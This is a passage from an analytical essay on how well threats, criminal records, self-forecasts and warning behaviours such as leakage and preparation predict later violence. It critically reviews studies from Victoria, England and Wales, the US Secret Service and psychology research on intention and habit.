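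Until another study repeats the finding, it is safest to conclude only that a clean record is not a reason to dismiss a threat. About a third of the people whose main offence was the threat went on to violence, and some of them had no earlier convictions. This does not show that a clean record makes a threat worse.

#### A larger cohort in England and Wales

In *Does Serious Offending Lead to Homicide?*, Soothill, Francis and Liu (2008) compare people convicted of threats to kill with people convicted of other serious offences, which the Victorian study did not do. They used the national index of convictions to identify everyone in England and Wales with a first conviction for threats to kill, arson, blackmail or kidnapping between 1979 and 2001, and then looked for later convictions for murder or manslaughter. Because some people were followed for much longer than others, and many had spent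 time in prison, they also estimated what share of each group would be convicted of homicide within 20 years at liberty.

| First conviction for | People | Later convicted of homicide | Average follow-up | Estimated share after 20 years at liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to kill | 9,816 | 56 (0.57%) | 9.1 years | 0.8% |
| Arson | 45,915 | 239 (0.52%) | 12.9 years | 0.8% |
| Blackmail | 5,774 | 32 (0.55%) | 12.4 years | 0.8% |
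| Kidnapping | 7,291 | 44 (0.60%) | 8.2 years | 1.0% |

About 1 in 3,000 men in the general population is convicted of homicide over 20 years. The people convicted of threats had roughly 24 times that risk, but their risk was no higher than that of the arsonists and blackmailers. If threats to kill revealed specific plans to kill, we would expect more homicide convictions after threats than after arson, and the simple percentages don't show this. The same table can also support the view that threats are strong evidence, because a spoken offence was as bad a sign as three offences that nobody would dismiss as talk.

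The simple percentages are also not adjusted for differences among the groups in age, sex and criminal record. When Soothill and colleagues adjusted for these and for the number of different serious offences, people whose first serious offence was a threat to kill had a 55% higher risk of homicide than people whose first was arson, with a margin of error from about 10% to just over 100%. This is the best available evidence that a threat has predictive value beyond a list of convictions, although it compares threateners with arsonists, not with people who have similar records and no serious offence of this kind.

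In the same model, the risk of homicide rose with the number of previous convictions, which contradicts the odd Victorian result. The model pooled all four offences, so prior convictions might still have had a different effect among the threateners alone, and its outcome was homicide rather than violence in general. Even so, with 353 homicides in the pooled data, it is better evidence of what a criminal record predicts than the Victorian odds ratio.

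In Victoria, 3% of threateners had a homicide conviction within ten years, compared with 0.57% in England and Wales after an average of nine. The Victorian figure rests on only 19 people, but chance alone would not produce a fivefold gap. Victoria's requirement that the threat frighten the victim may exclude empty threats. Soothill and colleagues also excluded anyone convicted of homicide before or at the same time as the threat conviction. Nobody has shown that either difference explains the gap, and a forecaster who applied the Victorian rate to an English case could overestimate the risk fivefold.

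Of 407 people with two or more convictions for threats to kill and none for the other three offences, only one was later convicted of homicide. Soothill and colleagues wonder whether "dogs that continue to bark don't bite". But only about two would have been convicted of homicide at the rate for people with a single threat conviction, so this result is no evidence that people who repeat threats are less dangerous, particularly as they were followed for less time.

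### How soon violence follows a threat

Ten-year conviction rates are little help to the officer deciding what to do tonight. *No Idle Threat* (2019) looked at a much shorter period, using incident reports on 236 people who had made threats in the Australian civil psychiatric system. Violence followed 55% of the threats, and 64% of that violence came within 24 hours, so about 35% of the threats were followed by violence within a day.

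Given these odds, a clinician who hears a threat on a ward would be unwise to wait and see. The figures still need two qualifications. First, staff write reports about incidents that worry them, so the sample probably leaves out many angry remarks that were not followed by violence, and *No Idle Threat* itself describes most violent threats as harmless expressions of emotion. Second, when a man shouts that he will hit a nurse and hits her a moment later, his threat is more the start of an assault than a forecast of one. The sooner violence follows a threat, the stronger the link between them looks in the data, but the less time anyone has to act on the threat.

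In Victorian sentencing data, the Sentencing Advisory Council found that when a threat case also included a violent offence, the violence had usually happened on the same day as the threat. But breaches of family violence orders usually came after the threat. A threat within a family may therefore be an early sign of continuing trouble, with time for someone to intervene.

In *No Idle Threat*, the patients who became violent had higher rates of intellectual disability than those who did not, and were more likely to have active symptoms after the threat. Previous violence did not distinguish the two groups. This raises doubts about using a person's record to decide how seriously to take their threat, but a history of violence may have been too common among these patients to distinguish them, as happens in forensic hospitals.

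Threats that therapists report to the police may be followed by less harm. In San Francisco, only 14% of the patients whose threats prompted the 337 notifications were later arrested. The low figure could mean that most of the threats were empty or that the warnings worked, and arrest records can't show which.

### Asking patients about their own risk

Self-forecasts are easier to study than threats because researchers can get them from anyone willing to answer a question, while threats come only from people who choose to make them. In the small study *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk*, high-risk inpatients' ratings of themselves did at least as well as two brief assessment tools. The study rests on the argument that patients have seen themselves in far more situations than any assessor has.

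The study found that 31% of patients who gave a high rating, meaning 3 or more, were seriously violent. Five of the ten violent patients had given a high rating, so 16 patients must have given one in total. The other published percentages fit a total of 61 patients, two fewer than the 63 whom the interviewers traced.

| Patient's own rating | Seriously violent | Not seriously violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
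| 3 to 5 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 10 | 51 | 61 |

A high self-rating about doubled the estimated risk, from 16% to 31%, while a low one reduced it only to 11%. The self-rating identified five of the ten violent patients, two more than the better of the two tools. For violence of any kind, which 23 patients committed, the self-rating had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for the tools.

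Before asking each patient about his risk of violence, the interviewers talked with him about his home life, relationships, temper and recent violent incidents, so that he would think about violence as something concrete that could happen to him. They also asked how concerned his therapist should be, which is easier to answer than a question about what he intends to do. The interview was for research, and 85% of the patients had sought treatment voluntarily, so they had less reason to understate their risk than patients who expect a high rating to lengthen their stay.

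This procedure makes it hard to separate the predictive value of a patient's forecast from that of his past conduct. A patient who has just spent an hour describing his recent fights may base his rating on them. If so, his forecast is accurate largely because he knows his own prior conduct, including fights that never reached a file. A clinician would still be right to ask him, but his accuracy would show the predictive value of prior conduct rather than any special insight into the future. The researchers could have tested this by checking whether the rating still added accuracy once they had counted the fights the patient described, but their tools captured only part of that history.

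The study measured violence mainly by asking the same patients about it two months later, which could also have favoured the self-ratings. Someone who conceals his temper in hospital may also conceal a later fight, and someone candid may report both, which would make self-ratings look more accurate than they are. In response to this concern, the study cites earlier research in which friends and relatives revealed only 4% more violence than patients did. That is reassuring, but with ten violent patients, even two or three hidden assaults could have changed the result noticeably.

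A larger Dutch study used case files to measure its outcome instead. Van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues (2015), in *Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making*, asked forensic outpatients to pick out their main risk factors and strengths, such as impulse control or social support, and to rate from 0 to 10 how well they were doing on each. Their case managers independently assessed the same list of factors and estimated the risk of violence. Of 201 patients, 196 completed the form at least once. The accuracy test used 175 pairs of assessments, and for 34 of these (19%) the case file recorded violent or criminal behaviour during the next six months.

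The patients' ratings had AUCs of 0.62 for risk factors and 0.65 for strengths. The case manager's estimate also had an AUC of 0.62, so training in the method gave the case manager no advantage over the patient. Combining the two gave 0.70, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 0.80. Each source added information the other lacked, as expected given how little they agreed. When a case manager named a key risk factor, the patient named the same one only 28% of the time. The factors patients chose for themselves predicted trouble, but those the case managers chose were little better than chance.

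In these ratings, patients described their present state, such as how well they were coping. Nobody asked them how likely they were to be violent, so the ratings are not quite self-forecasts. The outcome was also broader than violence, and included theft, drug dealing and driving without a licence. The figure of 0.70 is probably a little high, because van den Brink and colleagues chose the best combination of predictors and measured its accuracy in the same data.

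In support, they cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which questionnaires that offenders filled in about themselves predicted criminal justice outcomes as well as the best risk instruments did. There too, combining the two methods gave more accurate predictions than using either alone. Accurate forecasts do not necessarily help prevent violence, however. When the Dutch services used the patients' and case managers' assessments together to plan treatment, a randomised trial found no reduction in violent or criminal incidents.

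Psychiatrists already rely on this kind of evidence when the danger is to the patient himself. They routinely ask patients about suicidal thoughts, and there is far more research on threats of self-harm than on threats to others. A study cited in *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* found that inpatients' estimates of their risk of self-harm after discharge had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75, almost the same as the 0.74 for the high-risk inpatients' ratings of their own risk of violence. The estimates also improved on a measure of depression. Most self-harm is not fatal, so we can't infer much from this about how well patients can predict suicide. But it is evidence against the assumption that people cannot or will not report their own dangerous tendencies. Violence should be harder to forecast, because whether a man hits someone depends partly on what the other person does,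 which he knows much less about than he knows about himself.

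## The view that words count mainly together with preparation

People who hold the third view think the officer should look for preparation before deciding how seriously to take the threat. A planned attack takes work, such as getting a weapon and finding out when the target will be alone. A man who has started on that work has done more than talk, and he is better able to carry out the attack.

The view comes from threat assessment, particularly at the US Secret Service, which has to decide which of the many people with an unusual interest in the president to investigate. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, distinguish between making a threat, which anyone can do by uttering it, and posing one, which means being someone who may carry out an attack. Some people who make threats also pose one, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

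In April 1993, John Salvi told the leader of an anti-abortion protest near Boston that a man who had recently murdered an abortion doctor was a hero. The remark worried her, and she alerted a police officer that day. Prosecutors later charged Salvi with killing two people and wounding five at two clinics in December 1994. His remark was not a threat, and many people who praise killers never hurt anyone, so it could hardly have justified an arrest. On the view that words count mainly together with preparation, it was a reason to find out what else he was doing.

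This approach also uses conduct, but unlike a recidivism scale, it gives less weight to a person's record than to recent acts directed at a particular target. Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, give the example of a man serving several life sentences for killing bank customers during a robbery. He is clearly dangerous, but he may have no interest in attacking a governor and no means of doing so.

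### People who attacked public figures

The original evidence for this view comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, a Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or approached one intending to attack, between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected records on each person and interviewed 24 of them.

None of the 43 who carried out an attack had made a direct threat to the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target or a law enforcement agency. But two-thirds had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues. Some had written it only in a diary, which an investigator would probably not have seen in time, so fewer than two-thirds gave a usable warning.

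Criminal records would not have identified most of these people either. Few had been arrested for a violent crime, although about half had been physically violent at some point. Most had made preparations, such as choosing a target, learning where that person would be, obtaining a weapon and studying the security.

That finding is weaker than it looks, because people could hardly have been included in the group without some preparation. To get within range of a president with a gun, a person must first obtain the gun and find out where the president will be. The project did not study people who took some of these steps and then gave up, so it cannot show how often preparation leads to an attack.

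The absence of direct threats in the original study may be due partly to chance and partly to early intervention. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes an update of the project that covered 56 attacks by 58 people, and direct threats preceded about 5% of the attacks. If 5% were the true rate, a sample of 43 attackers would contain no direct threats about one time in nine. Fein and Vossekuil add that prompt responses to threatening messages may have stopped many people from acting, which would have kept them out of the study.

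These results, like those of the earlier studies of people who pursued public figures, may not apply to a man who threatens someone he knows well, such as a former business partner.

### Attackers who told somebody else

Attackers leak their plans to others more often than they threaten their targets, partly because telling a friend is less risky. The friend may not take the remark seriously or may not want to report it. But most attackers don't need to tell even a friend, so there must be other reasons too.

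Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out public shootings that killed at least four people in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told a third party that they intended to do harm. Only 35, about a fifth of the total, had specifically mentioned a shooting. They mostly told people they saw in daily life, such as partners and co-workers, while three told a mental health professional and two told the police. Young shooters disclosed their intent far more often than older ones, and 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools had done so.

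*Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026), a newer study, gives a figure almost twice as high, reporting that 150 of 175 perpetrators (85.7%) had leaked. Stateline's *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* repeated this figure without explaining how the researchers had chosen the cases. They began with 370 mass public shootings from 1999 to 2024 and kept only the 171 in which they had identified warning behaviours and communications, so 85.7% is not an estimate of the rate among all perpetrators. If none of the perpetrators they left out had leaked, the rate for all 378 would be 40%. The true rate is probably higher than that, since some leakage never becomes public.

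Schildkraut and colleagues use "direct threat" for any explicitly worded threat, whoever heard it, so their finding that 43.4% of their perpetrators made direct threats only seems to contradict the Secret Service study. For example, they would count a student who tells a friend that he will shoot people at school tomorrow, but Fein and Vossekuil would not.

#### Why they leak

Peterson and colleagues think leakage is often a cry for help. Shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal before the shooting also had higher odds. The researchers found no link between leakage and seeking fame, but only 12 of the 170 shooters had that motive, which is too few to rule one out.

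Research on terrorists points the other way. Hagy, in *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, used a database of 319 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, compiled by CNA, a non-profit research organisation. Those who wanted fame were about three times as likely to leak as the rest, and those obsessed with mass violence about seven times as likely. These figures use a narrow definition of leakage that excludes signs such as wearing extremist symbols but includes livestreaming the attack. Livestreaming happens too late to help anyone predict the attack, and fame-seekers have an obvious reason to do it. Suicidal terrorists also leaked more often, but CNA (2025) calculated that suicidality accounted for less than 2% of the variation in leakage.

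The motives probably differ between groups, and they matter when deciding how to respond to a report. If a suicidal teenager talks about a shooting because he wants someone to intervene, expelling him could make things worse.

#### What samples of attackers leave out

All of these studies start with people who attacked, so the officer cannot use them to estimate what share of people who say such things go on to attack. That share was tiny in the invented population of 20,000 speakers.

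Studies of prior conduct have the same problem. Hagy and McBride (2026) point out in *Domestic Terrorism and Histories of Violence Perpetration* that their database contains no peaceful extremists, so it cannot show whether a criminal record makes an extremist more likely to turn violent. Of the 319 terrorists they studied, 98 had a known history of violence and 94 had no criminal record. Whether a terrorist had a record did not predict whether his attack killed or injured anyone.

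They do cite one comparison that includes such people, in which 68.4% of violent extremists had expressed a desire to engage in violence, compared with 28.6% of non-violent radicals and about 7% of the general population. If one in 20 radicals turned violent, these figures would imply a risk of about 11% for those who had expressed the desire and 2% for those who had not. Such a statement would be well worth knowing about, but nearly nine in ten of the radicals who made one would not turn violent.

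Preparation can be just as ambiguous as talk. Where Schildkraut and colleagues could trace how a perpetrator got a gun, the source was most often a licensed dealer. Where they could date the acquisition, it came on average 430 days before the shooting. Buying a gun from a shop is legal and common in the United States, so an investigator would have learned little from a purchase more than a year old.

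Preparation can also go unnoticed. Schildkraut and colleagues collected more than 154,000 pages of records but found evidence of research or planning by only 99 of the 175 perpetrators. An officer who took words seriously only after finding preparation would miss many attackers, especially since he would have far less information than the researchers had.

### Eight warning behaviours

Threat assessors have tried to make the search for preparation more systematic. In 2012 Meloy and colleagues proposed eight "warning behaviours" that may show the risk of a planned attack is rising quickly. Two are statements, and the rest are acts or states of mind that an assessor infers from what the person says and does.

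Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested the list on people who had made threats, including many who were not violent afterwards. They recruited 257 adults in the United States and Canada through a website that pays people for small online tasks. All of them said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. The researchers excluded anyone whose threat came in the same situation as the violence, so threats shouted during a fight did not count. Of the participants, 133 (52%) said they had later committed or attempted violence.

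| Warning behaviour | What it means | Reported by the 133 who were violent | Reported by the 124 who were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | A "warrior mentality", or identifying with earlier attackers, soldiers or the police | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests whether the person can do it | 62% | 15% |
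| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to be violent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing distress or desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target in person or in writing | 83% | 73% |

(The paper gives most of these percentages as shares of all 257 people. The table recalculates them for each group.)

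Direct threats did little to distinguish people who were later violent from those who were not. Of the people who had threatened the target directly, 55% were later violent, compared with 52% of the whole sample. Leakage was a much better predictor, as 83% of the people who had leaked were later violent, compared with 80% of those who had researched, planned or prepared.

This result fits poorly with the third view, since talking to a third party was as strong a sign as preparation when each was considered alone. But the same people often did both, so Almond and colleagues also tested what each behaviour added, using stepwise regression. This method starts with the best single predictor and keeps adding others as long as they improve the prediction. It selected pathway behaviour, then energy burst, then novel aggression. Each was associated with about three or four times the odds of violence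 when the other two were held constant. Leakage and direct threats did not significantly improve the prediction beyond these three.

On these data, an assessor who already knows about a man's preparations learns little more from hearing that he told his brother. But most of the behaviours were strongly correlated, and when predictors overlap this much, chance partly determines which ones a stepwise method selects. Almond and colleagues did not check the selection in a second sample. An assessor is also more likely to hear about the conversation than about the preparations, and may learn of the preparations only by following up what the brother reports.

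*Differentiating between harmless and harmful threats* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same 257 people, considered a wider range of information. It found that the most robust predictors were past problems with violence, past problems with treatment or supervision, the number of warning behaviours, feeling rejected by the victim, and recent substance use. Prior conduct and current warning signs therefore each improved prediction beyond what the other provided. This is the most direct support for combining them, and it contradicts the odd Victorian finding that earlier convictions lowered the risk.

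#### How far to trust the survey

Both analyses depend on what people remembered and chose to report, sometimes years later, about a threat, the period before it and any violence that followed. Someone who went on to hit a man may remember his earlier curiosity about the man's movements as planning. He may also count the assault as novel aggression, making the predictor and the outcome the same event. Almond and colleagues told participants to consider only what came before the violence, but acknowledge that some may not have done so.

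Some of the answers are hard to believe. Twenty-four people, 9% of the sample, reported an actual or attempted homicide. By comparison, about 4% of the Victorians convicted of threats to kill were convicted of homicide or attempted homicide over the next ten years. Convictions miss some crimes, but it would be surprising if people paid $7.50 to answer an online survey were more likely to commit or attempt homicide than people convicted of threats to kill.

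Almond and colleagues removed 88 of the original 345 participants for giving inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened. Participants who carelessly answered yes to everything could have passed that check, and they would have made all the behaviours look predictive. They can't explain the whole pattern, though, because they would also have reported direct threats, which were almost unrelated to the other behaviours.

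Even if every survey answer were true, the high rates of later violence would not apply to threats in general. If 5% of people who make threats were later violent, and pathway behaviour were as common among the violent and the non-violent as it was in the survey, about 16% of those who showed pathway behaviour would later be violent, compared with 80% in the survey.

### Combining the signs into a judgement

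An assessor with a list of behaviours still needs a way to decide how much weight to give each one. An actuarial tool such as FoVOx weights them with a formula, but planned attacks are too rare to estimate the weights well. Threat assessors instead use structured professional judgement, in which they review a fixed list of factors and then judge the risk without a formula.

The assessor begins by collecting information from several sources, such as police files, online posts, people who know the person and often the person himself. Interviewing the person can make him aware that others have noticed his behaviour, but Fein and colleagues caution that it can also push a desperate person to act sooner. The assessor then decides whether each factor on the list is present. Next, the assessor asks first whether the person's behaviour is consistent with an attack, and then whether he is moving towards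 one or away from it. Finally, the assessor makes a plan to reduce the risk and revises it as circumstances change.

For the man who threatened his former business partner, a hunting rifle bought ten years ago would be weak evidence. If he had phoned the partner's office twice this week to ask when the partner leaves, and had given away his dog, the officer would have reason to suspect both planning and desperation, though no formula converts those facts into a percentage. Almond and colleagues recommend assessing anyone who shows even one warning behaviour, if resources permit, and giving priority to people who show more. In their survey, the violent group reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviours and the non-violent group 2.1. If the counts in both groups followed a bell curve, a simple count of the behaviours would have an AUC of about 0.84. That is much higher than the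 established tools achieve, which is another reason to suspect that the survey exaggerates the differences.

Assessors using their own judgement can consider facts that no tool lists, but two of them may weigh the same facts differently. Research teams reduce this problem by having several people read each file. Peterson and colleagues had coders enter every item four times, and their final review changed only 2% of the entries. This shows that people with enough time and a complete record can agree on whether a shooter leaked their plans, but not that two officers with an incomplete record would agree on how dangerous a living person is.

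For ordinary violence, structured judgement has no clear advantage over formulas. The HCR-20, which Almond and colleagues describe as the most widely used structured judgement tool, did about as well as the other tools in forensic hospitals. The Dutch case managers who used a structured method predicted violence no better than their own patients did.

The evidence on terrorism is more specific to planned attacks. The TRAP-18, a list for assessing possible terrorists, combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance. Almond and colleagues describe three studies that compared people who had carried out or attempted terrorist violence with others who had caused concern. In all three, the violent group more often showed pathway behaviour, identification and last resort behaviour.

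The results for the other behaviours were less consistent. Leakage did not distinguish the groups in the first study but was linked to violence in the other two, which covered German Islamists and American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority. Energy burst and novel aggression, two of the three behaviours that the stepwise analysis selected among the online participants, were linked to violence in one of those two studies and to its absence in the other. Only the third, preparation, held up in every study, so the studies support the central claim of the third view better than they support the full list of behaviours.

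Researchers have studied warning behaviours by looking back at cases whose outcome is already known, so they may know more about an attacker's past and also read too much into it. Almond and colleagues call for studies that record the behaviours when a threat first comes to light and then follow everyone over time.

### How prevention distorts the evidence

In April 2024 police in Maryland arrested a teenager who had written a plan for two school shootings. He had told someone he met in hospital about the document, and that person reported him. Hagy describes this as an attack that the report prevented, though no one can know whether the teenager would have gone through with it. A study that counted only completed attacks would record him as someone who revealed his intentions and prepared but was not violent.

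Such errors do not cancel out if the police respond mainly to the most worrying cases. Suppose that 1,000 people make threats, and 100 of them have also begun to prepare. Without police action, 40 of those 100 would attack, as would 9 of the other 900. The police investigate everyone who has prepared and stop 36 of the 40. A researcher would then find that 4% of the people who had prepared attacked, compared with 1% of the others, even though the risk for the first group was 40% without police action. If the police had stopped 39, both rates would be 1%, and preparation would seem to make no difference.

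Threats against a president get a quick response, while remarks to a friend often get none. This difference may help explain why direct threats look like such poor predictors in studies of public figures. Schildkraut and colleagues found that, of 150 perpetrators who leaked their intentions, observers had reported only 66 and had told the police about 45. Studies of completed attacks will therefore tend to contain few people who threatened the target and many who confided in someone who kept quiet.

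One remedy is to study foiled attacks as well. Schildkraut and colleagues cite Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2024), who compare leakage in foiled and completed attacks. Such comparisons include some of the cases that prevention removes, but they are also biased. The police often discover a plot because the plotter told someone, so leakage will be common among foiled attacks even if it is unrelated to how determined the attacker was. The comparisons also omit plotters who tell nobody and then give up.

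When critics count flagged people who did no harm as false alarms, defenders of threat assessment can fairly reply that intervention may have prevented an attack. But they could use the same argument to excuse any false alarm. The argument is more convincing when the police found a loaded gun and a dated plan than when they found only an angry message. To distinguish prevented attacks from false alarms, an agency would have to record how far each person had got when it stepped in and what it did to stop them. It would also have to follow the people it decided to leave alone, because only their later conduct is unaffected by its intervention.

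## When intentions predict better than past behaviour, and when they do not

People who trust prior conduct and people who take threats seriously often have different harms in mind. Recidivism research deals mainly with offenders who repeat earlier offences, while threat assessors worry about attacks that a person has never tried and may try only once. The two groups also consider different time periods. A tool such as FoVOx covers one or two years, but a nurse who hears a threat needs to judge the risk that night.

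Psychologists have studied both differences, though mostly in health and everyday behaviour such as exercise, voting, giving blood and wearing a seat belt. These behaviours are very different from violence, but people readily tell researchers about their past behaviour and their intentions, and many then do what they intended. These studies can therefore compare the two as predictors in the same people, which the recidivism studies did not do.

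### Habits and rare acts

Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, combined the results of 64 studies and argued that past behaviour predicts future behaviour by two routes. One is habit. When someone often repeats an act in the same setting, the setting begins to trigger the act with little thought. A man who drives the same car to work every morning doesn't decide each time to fasten his seat belt.

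Past behaviour can also affect future behaviour through intention. Someone who does a thing rarely, or in changing circumstances, has to think about whether and how to do it. Past behaviour still influences what they decide, because people tend to infer from having done something that they favour it, and they like to be consistent. A woman who gave blood last year may intend to give again partly because she gave before. But if she has since changed her mind, her earlier donation should be a poor guide to what she will do.

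To test this, Ouellette and Wood sorted behaviours by how often people have the chance to perform them and how stable the setting is. They compared frequent acts in stable settings with rare acts in changing ones, because the two features usually went together. The weights in the table show how strongly each predictor is related to later behaviour when the other is held constant.

| | Daily or weekly acts in stable settings | Acts possible only a few times a year, in changing settings |
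|---|---|---|
| Examples | Exercise, seat belt use, church attendance | Voting, blood donation, flu vaccination |
| Correlation of past with later behaviour | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of intention with later behaviour | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Weight of past behaviour | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Weight of intention | 0.27 | 0.62 |

These correlations show how much each predictor adds to the other. For frequent acts, past behaviour alone explains about 41% of the variation in later behaviour, and intentions add only four percentage points. For rare acts, past behaviour explains 14%, and intentions add 32 points. If the forecaster starts with intentions instead, past behaviour adds ten points for frequent acts and one for rare acts.

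On these figures, past behaviour adds little to a forecast of a rare act once the forecaster knows what the person intends. But this result rests on only eight studies of frequent acts and six of rare ones, and the findings within each group varied much more than chance would explain. In a simpler average over a slightly different set of studies, the correlation for intention was almost the same for both kinds of act (0.52 and 0.55), while the correlation for past behaviour fell from 0.59 for frequent acts to 0.27 for rare ones. The safer conclusion is that past behaviour predicts rare acts less well than frequent ones, not that intentions predict rare acts better.

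Some violence is close to habitual, as when a man hits his wife in the same kitchen most Saturdays after the same amount of drink. Other violence, such as a planned attack on a former business partner, follows from an intention. But a good deal of violence is both infrequent and unplanned. Someone who punches a stranger in a queue may have no habit of punching people and may have formed no intention before the quarrel began, so neither habit nor prior intention explains what he did.

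### What larger analyses found

Two later meta-analyses support the idea that intentions and past behaviour both help predict future behaviour, but give less support to the claim that the importance of each depends on the kind of act.

Hagger, Polet and Lintunen (2018), in *The Reasoned Action Approach Applied to Health Behavior*, reanalysed 86 datasets on health behaviour, 33 of which included a measure of past behaviour. Without past behaviour in the model, intention had a weight of 0.37 in predicting behaviour. When they added past behaviour, the weight of intention fell to 0.18, while past behaviour had a weight of 0.41. The share of variation the model explained rose from 24% to 34%. Part of the apparent predictive value of intention therefore comes from past behaviour, since people who say they will go running next week often went running last week.

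The same could be true of threats, since people who make them tend to have criminal records. The fall in the weight of intention from 0.37 to 0.18 is a reason to distrust any estimate of the predictive value of threats that ignores prior conduct, although intention kept some weight.

Hagger, Polet and Lintunen also compared behaviours that people can perform often with those they can perform only rarely. They expected past behaviour to matter more for the frequent ones, as Ouellette and Wood had found. The difference was not significant, and past behaviour tended to matter more for the rare ones. However, they had classified behaviours by frequency alone, without considering how stable the setting was, and only 16 studies concerned rare behaviours, so the test may have missed a real difference.

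The largest analysis, *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), measured habit more directly. Most of its 267 studies asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that they do an act automatically. Habit had more weight for acts that people can repeat often in stable settings (0.26) than for other acts (0.18), as the theory predicts. But intention had almost the same weight for both (0.30 and 0.31), although strong habits are supposed to weaken the effect of intentions. One possible reason is that every sample mixes people who have formed the habit with people who have not.

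In the 2023 study, habit also accounted for little of the predictive value of past behaviour. In the model that included all three predictors, about 12% of the total effect of past behaviour ran through habit, 20% through intention and the remaining two-thirds through neither. (The text of the paper puts the share for habit at about a quarter, but its table gives 12%.) Some of the remainder may be habit that the questionnaires failed to capture. The rest presumably reflects lasting causes of the original behaviour, such as people's temperament, their friends or where they live.

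This fits the argument that a record can predict violence whatever its causes. It also means that an earlier assault can help predict a later one even if the later one is not habitual.

### What happens when an intention changes

These results are all correlations, so they do not show whether intentions affect behaviour. A person's circumstances could produce both the intention and the act. Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, which collected 47 experiments. In each, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group.

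On average the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (d = 0.66) and behaviour by 0.36. If both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 68% of the time, but would do more of the behaviour only about 60% of the time. (Guessing would give 50%.)

Intentions affect behaviour, but a change in what people intend produces a smaller change in what they do. Even that smaller change may not be entirely due to intention, because a treatment that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. According to the 2023 analysis by Hagger and colleagues, Webb and Sheeran found a closer link between intention and behaviour for acts that were unlikely to become habits. This finding comes from experiments and agrees with Ouellette and Wood's.

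If the officer talks a man out of his plan, an attack should therefore become less likely, though probably by less than the change in the man's stated intentions would suggest. The effect should be larger for a man planning his first attack than for one who gets into a fight every weekend.

### Whether the statement matches the act

Even a sincere intention is a poor predictor of an act it does not closely match. In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out a principle of correspondence, which holds that attitudes and intentions predict behaviour best when the question matches the behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) lists four elements that should match: the action, its target, the context and the time. Asking someone whether he intends to go to the gym on Tuesday is therefore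 a better way to predict whether he will go than asking whether he intends to live more healthily.

Ouellette and Wood applied part of this principle when they chose their studies, leaving out the few in which the attitude question concerned one thing, such as a healthy diet, and the behaviour was another, such as exercise. Their correlations therefore show how well intentions predict behaviour when researchers ask about the behaviour they measure. Few threats identify the predicted behaviour as clearly. "You'll be sorry" leaves out the action, the context and the time, so a forecaster who uses it to predict a shooting on Friday should expect much lower accuracy than the studies of voting and vaccination achieved.

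A man who says that he will shoot his former partner in the office car park on Friday has specified the action, target, context and time. By the principle of correspondence, his statement should be better than a vague one at distinguishing people who will carry out that attack from people who will not. He may still be unlikely to do it, because the more exactly a statement describes an act, the lower the base rate of that act. Few people shoot anyone in a particular car park on a particular day.

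This helps to explain why people in Victoria who threatened to kill often went on to commit violence but rarely killed the person they had threatened. A fair test of correspondence would compare how much the threat raised the risk of each outcome above that outcome's base rate.

Prior conduct also predicts better when it corresponds closely to the behaviour being predicted. In most of the health studies, people reported their past and later behaviour in answer to nearly identical questions. Hagger and colleagues (2018) point out that this similarity probably inflates the link between past and later behaviour, and that intention questions often match the measure of behaviour less closely. Past behaviour therefore had an advantage in these studies that a criminal record may lack. For example, four assaults in pubs correspond closely to a fifth, but they differ from a planned killing in action,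 target and context.

#### Intentions that last

An intention can also change before the occasion arises. Experience seems to make intentions steadier, up to a point. In *Paradoxical Effects of Experience* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2017), a study cited in the 2018 analysis, intentions best predicted a behaviour among people who had performed it a moderate number of times. Intentions predicted less well among people who performed it very often, seemingly because they acted out of habit.

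This complicates the advice to rely on intentions when the act is new. A man with no history of violence has no habit that could override his intention, but he also has no experience from which to judge whether he can carry it out. He may discover in the moment that he can't. Threat assessors count novel aggression, a first act of violence by which someone tests himself, as a warning behaviour. It would matter because someone who has committed such an act has a better idea of what he is able to do.

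### Stated intentions to offend

Wearing a seat belt is very different from committing a crime, and the large reviews cover little in between. The 2018 analysis sorted 81 studies by type of behaviour. Only 11 concerned acts that put health at risk, such as drug use, which was too few for a separate estimate.

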